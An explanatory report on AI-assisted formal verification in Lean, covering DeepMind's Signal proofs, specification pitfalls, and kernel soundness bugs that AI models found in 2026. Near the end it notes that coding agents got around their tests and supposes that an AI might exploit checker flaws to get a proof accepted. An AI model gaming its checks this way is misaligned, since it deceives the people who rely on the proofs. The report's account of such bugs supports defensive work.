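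The proofs depend on specifications and a model of how the processor works, which together contain about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. That is about five times the length of a Lean kernel. The researchers verified only a small program built around libsignal for one-to-one chats, not the whole library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. The proofs don't cover group chats, Signal's servers or key generation, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* also lists the phone apps and timing leaks among the gaps.

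### Signal Shot

DeepMind's proofs overlap with the Lean FRO's effort to verify Signal, which de Moura had helped launch seven months earlier. Signal, the Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, announced the effort, called Signal Shot, at a workshop in Paris in April 2026. The project is open to outside contributors, and in *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) the verification company Cryspen offered its tools and expertise.

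In the first stage of the Beneficial AI Foundation's plan, one group models the Signal protocol and its attackers in Lean and proves security properties of the model. Another group translates Signal's Rust functions with Aeneas and proves each one correct. The next stage connects the two efforts so that the security properties apply to the code.

The Lean FRO's roadmap from September lists no finished Signal proofs, and DeepMind has reached much of the goal with proofs about one program compiled for one type of processor. Signal Shot could still add proofs about the Rust source, which would carry over to other processors for anyone who trusts the compiler. Signal's engineers could also read theorems about the functions they wrote.

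### Why proofs about large programs get slow

Signal Shot also depends on the faster framework that Ullrich's team was building. To verify a program, a tool usually goes through it one instruction at a time and works out what remains to be proved. In Lean, a program twice as long took much more than twice as long to verify, and researchers had documented the same problem in Rocq.

Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the problem to a small example. A program reads a number b, copies it to a, and then repeats two instructions n times: double a, then subtract b. The theorem is that a ends up equal to the number the program read. This is easy to see, because each round takes a from b to 2b and back to b. Yet with Lean's standard tactic framework, the time to prove it grew faster than the length of the program.

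Each instruction lengthens the description of the program's state, so a tactic that goes through the whole description again at every step takes longer each time. If step k takes k units of work, n steps take 1 + 2 + … + n, or about n²/2. A program with ten times as many instructions therefore takes about a hundred times as much work.

The new framework, SymM, avoids much of this. It stores repeated parts of a description only once and reuses the results of earlier simplifications. On Erbsen's example, the time now grows in proportion to the length of the program, up to the 1,000 rounds the team tested.

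The Lean FRO also tried SymM on Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built in Lean. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny. In preliminary results, the new version was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks and close on the other three. This weakens one practical reason for preferring Dafny, although the Lean FRO ran the comparison itself and the benchmarks are far smaller than Signal.

### Success rates

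All these projects are successes that their makers chose to publish, whereas benchmarks also include failures. In Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, a model must write the code, the specification and the proof. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that the best model in 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and a good specification for 51.0%, but a successful proof for only 3.6%. Each model had one attempt per task.

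An agent that can read Lean's error messages and try again does much better. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the verification company Galois found that the newly released Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps on its own, but still needed the engineer to act as project manager. Less than a year later, the agents that built Radix needed almost no management.

The 2025 tests in which models did better in Dafny than in Lean are out of date for the same reason. They also required less work from models in Dafny, whose solver finds many proofs by itself, than in Lean, where models had to write more of the argument. The DeepMind project shows that agents can now write very large proofs in Lean, but not whether they would have finished sooner or spent less with Dafny or Verus.

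Claude also worked mostly in Lean when it modelled Anthropic's agent software and proposed the 16 fixes. But Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that such a proof applies to the model the AI wrote, which may differ from the code. SymCrypt and the DeepMind project avoid most of this risk by deriving their proofs from the real Rust or the machine code.

### What the Lean FRO is building next

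The Lean FRO now plans only six months ahead because it thinks the field changes too quickly for a yearly plan. For September 2026 to February 2027, its main software task is to improve the tool that turns a program and its specification into statements to prove. It also plans to let programmers write specifications directly inside step-by-step Lean programs and to make SymM faster, but it lists moving Aeneas to SymM, the change that matters most for Signal Shot, only as future work.

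The Lean FRO says its AI-written Hex libraries compete with the best unverified ones, and it plans to release more. Algebra suits the method because mathematicians have already defined what the right answers are.

Much of the other work is for AI agents, which de Moura expects to become Lean's main users. Agents already account for a large share of `grind` use, so the team wants it to fail quickly and report the reason when it cannot finish a proof. Agents connect to Lean through lean-beam, a tool available as a preview. The Lean FRO plans to ship it with Lean and let agents resume from saved work, so they don't have to wait for Lean to reprocess the same files.

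## Whether people can trust the specification and the proof checker

Even if AI writes both the code and the proof, someone still has to read the specification and confirm that it matches what people meant. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI* (18 February 2026), de Moura called this a "human contract" that no amount of automation can remove. He was writing mainly about mathematics, but the same applies to software, because a proof that a program meets a specification is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the specification requires.

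De Moura thinks many people could learn to do this, because reading formal statements is much easier than writing them. Lean's editor helps by showing the type of any expression the reader points at and by jumping to its definition.

### Is there less to read?

Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof. Few people could audit the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but its statement is short.

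*Why Lean?* (2026) cites an estimate from the Lean Atlas paper that 95–99% of proofs need no human review if the reader trusts Lean's checker and Mathlib. That would cut the reading by a factor of 20 to 100. The reduction is even larger in DeepMind's work on Signal.

But these ratios overstate how much less people have to read than in ordinary code review. Without formal verification there would be no proof to read, so the specification should be compared with the code. Cedar does well by that measure, since its Lean model is much shorter than the production code. The Signal project does less well because 26,000 trusted lines are a lot to review carefully.

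People may skim specifications as they skim code. Miranda concedes that this is still a problem, though there is much less to read.

### How specifications go wrong

Sometimes the specification is missing. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan blames a missing specification for the crash in lean-zip's archive parser. Anyone who had heard that lean-zip was verified could easily have assumed the proofs covered the parser.

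A specification can also be too weak, like lean-zip's round-trip theorem, or there can be an inconsistency, as in the earlier verification of the Rabia protocol.

A statement can look right but mean something else. Rute (2025) pointed out in *A better Lean checker* that a file can change the definition behind a familiar symbol. If "+" is redefined as multiplication, then "1 + 0 = 0" is true, and Lean displays it as a proved theorem. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, which is valid under that definition, but a reader who looks only at the theorem would be misled.

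The user gives the Lean FRO's tool comparator a trusted copy of the statement, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves it. But comparator cannot check whether the user wrote the right statement.

De Moura argues that trying to prove code meets a bad specification exposes wrong assumptions. If the specification requires something the code does not do, the proof cannot be completed. But this does not catch a specification that requires too little, since a weak statement is usually easier to prove. Miranda writes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is "worse than no proof at all".

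People have to test specifications to find the weak ones, as Microsoft and DeepMind did. So de Moura's method reduces the amount of review and moves the remaining review to the specification, where a mistake can make wrong code look proved correct.

### Can AI explain the specification?

In the post of 18 February, de Moura rejects the idea of having AI translate formal statements into ordinary language so that people don't have to read the originals. He argues that the translation could introduce an error "at exactly the point where correctness matters most". If someone claims to have proved an important result, he says, you need to inspect the formal statement itself, not an AI's summary.

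De Moura sounds more optimistic in the essay ten days later. He notes that a specification for a medical device or a voting system involves values as well as logic, so somebody has to decide what "correct" means. Making the specification public lets others examine that decision. Most people affected by it cannot read Lean, but he suggests AI can explain the specification to them in plain language.

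The two positions are consistent if people use the AI's explanation as a guide to the formal statement and someone competent still checks the statement itself. An engineer could ask an AI what a definition does, then read the definition to check the answer. A voter who cannot read Lean has to trust either the AI or an expert who has checked its explanation. The essay does not mention the need for a competent person to check the statement, and without that check the AI's explanation becomes the unchecked summary that de Moura had warned against.

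### The case for several kernels

Even a perfect specification does not help if the checker accepts a false proof. In March 2026 de Moura argued that several independent kernels protect users from a bug in any one of them. If different people write the kernels in different languages, they are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a false proof that one kernel accepts should fail in another. He claimed that an attacker would need to find the same bug in every kernel.

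Tristan Stérin tested how well proof checkers resist such attacks by having Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False, a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts such a proof can be made to accept anything. Claude found seven of these proofs in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel.

This was a good result for Lean, but the comparison was uneven because Claude had better expert hints for Rocq. The result also showed only that one model had failed to find a bug in Lean's kernel. People using newer models found several that summer.

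### The Collatz "disproof"

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1*, released on 22 July 2026, fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect people who used comparator.

The next bug involved a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for decades. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted Kumar's proof.

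The forum user skybrian quotes de Moura's account at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug involved inductive types, which programmers define by listing the ways to build their values. The tree in de Moura's demonstration is an inductive type. One inductive type can be nested inside another, as when each node of a tree holds a list of subtrees. Lean's kernel handles nesting by generating an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that it never used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what had been supplied for it. Lean's front end does check it, so the bug could be triggered only by sending a definition directly to the kernel.

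Nanoda did check that spot, but an unrelated bug kept it from verifying a type name in expressions that extract a field from a value. Kumar's file contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the old version of nanoda accepted.

Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that AI models had simply become good enough to find such bugs.

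On 28 July Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False and reported it, and the Lean team pushed a fix one hour later. The patched version, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), is dated the same day.

The episode showed that de Moura's March claim was too strong. An attacker can write a single proof that exploits a different bug in each kernel, so the kernels don't need to share a bug. In the postmortem, he replied that checking with an independent kernel "still works", since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. He added that users need current versions of both programs. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected Kumar's file.

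Another checker, lean4lean, did have the same bug as the official kernel. Its code for inductive types is a port of the official code, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as not really independent.

### More bugs in August and September

The Lean team then looked for more problems. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, lists fixes for three soundness bugs besides the two from July. One of them could affect comparator users unless they also used an external checker such as nanoda.

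A harder case for de Moura's argument came in September. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models. In one, when the kernel could not determine whether an expression was a proposition, it treated the expression as not being one instead of rejecting it, and so skipped a safety check. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, the checker that is not really independent, does not have this bug.

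Independent kernels did better against the other two bugs. One came from the way the official kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons, which could make its answer depend on the order of the comparisons. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for this bug, and nanoda caught both. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, so it could not affect a kernel that doesn't use it.

According to the release notes, all three require deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source and not for people compiling their own ordinary code. They therefore matter for AI-written proofs, which de Moura wants people to accept without trusting the AI. An AI that has to produce a proof might also look for a flaw in the checker, as the coding agents in de Moura's and Lorica's examples got around their tests.

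### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz bug in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He criticized Lean's kernel for containing too much. He said he was not gloating, because Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and someone might find a terrible one tomorrow.

Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types and generates the rules for reasoning about each new type. The Collatz bug was in this part of the kernel. Isabelle and similar systems build such types outside the kernel from a few simple principles. If the code that builds them has a bug, the kernel should reject the result. HOL Light, one of these systems, has a kernel of about 500 lines, a tenth as long as a fast Lean kernel.

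In return, Lean stores a complete record of each proof, which other programs can recheck, and its built-in rules keep these records from becoming enormous. HOL Light normally keeps only the theorem. De Moura's defence relies on independent kernels rechecking Lean's proofs, so it depends partly on the design that Paulson criticises.

Still, the bugs weaken de Moura's argument that the kernel is safe because it is small enough to audit completely. The kernel may be that small, but human readers had missed errors that AI models found in one summer.

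The same models can help fix the problem. The September release added checks on the rules the kernel generates for inductive types. Older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, have bugs that could make Lean accept false results and that nobody would find by reading the kernel's own code, so the release also requires a recent version.

There are now many more kernels to compare. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean proof checkers, listed 36 entries. Some are versions of the same program, so fewer than 36 are independent. The official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite. This is good evidence that they no longer have the bugs the suite covers, but weaker evidence that they have no undiscovered bugs.

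Rechecking also takes little computing time now. By the site's measure, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, and the fastest checker needs 63 seconds.

### When the program differs from its definition

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that fitted in a screenshot, whereas Anthropic's real formalisation has 13 million lines. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the false proof to a function that extracts part of a text string. For extremely large positions, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string.

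A Lean function can have two versions. The kernel uses the logical definition to check proofs, but the compiled program may run separate code, written in a language such as C++, for speed. Lean's developers intend the two to agree, but the kernel does not check that they do.

Usually a mismatch cannot affect a proof, because the kernel never runs the compiled code. But Lean has a tactic, `native_decide`, that runs a compiled program and accepts its answer as part of a proof. Trail of Bits used it to prove that the piece of text was not empty. Lean's ordinary evaluation proved that the text was empty, and the contradiction let Trail of Bits prove any statement.

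This was not a kernel bug. When a proof uses `native_decide`, Lean lists an extra assumption among the proof's axioms, showing that the proof relies on the compiler. Anyone who checked the axioms for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could have seen this assumption. The Lean team merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch itself within five days.

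For software, the mismatch matters even if nobody uses `native_decide`. If an engineer proved that a Lean program using this function handles text correctly, the theorem would be true of the definition, but the running program could still give a wrong answer. More kernels would not help, because they all check the same definition. No kernel could have caught the overflow that Gopinathan found in Lean's runtime, either.

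The trusted base of a program written in Lean therefore includes the compiler, the runtime and any hand-written replacements for Lean functions.

### Making independent checks routine

The Lean FRO wants every user to run external checks routinely, and it plans new commands for this in its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027. `lake check` will export a project's proofs and recheck them with the official kernel. Users will be able to name another checker, such as nanoda, or add the option `--paranoid` to run every kernel that comes with Lean. Comparator will also come with Lean.

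These measures would apply the main practical lesson of the Collatz bug. Updating Lean would also update the bundled kernels, so people would be less likely to rely on an old one. Running several kernels would also give users some protection when two share a bug, as the official kernel and nanoda apparently did in September.

The Lean FRO also plans to keep strengthening the kernel, support new external kernels and work with AI research teams that have access to next-generation models. This should let it find some bugs before attackers with similar models do.

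Another planned change is a mode in which `lake build`, the command that compiles a Lean project, skips the official kernel. Users would then run `lake check` with the kernel of their choice. The Lean FRO hopes that separating the two steps will clarify what a successful build guarantees. A user who builds a project but forgets to run `lake check` would have proofs that no kernel has checked.
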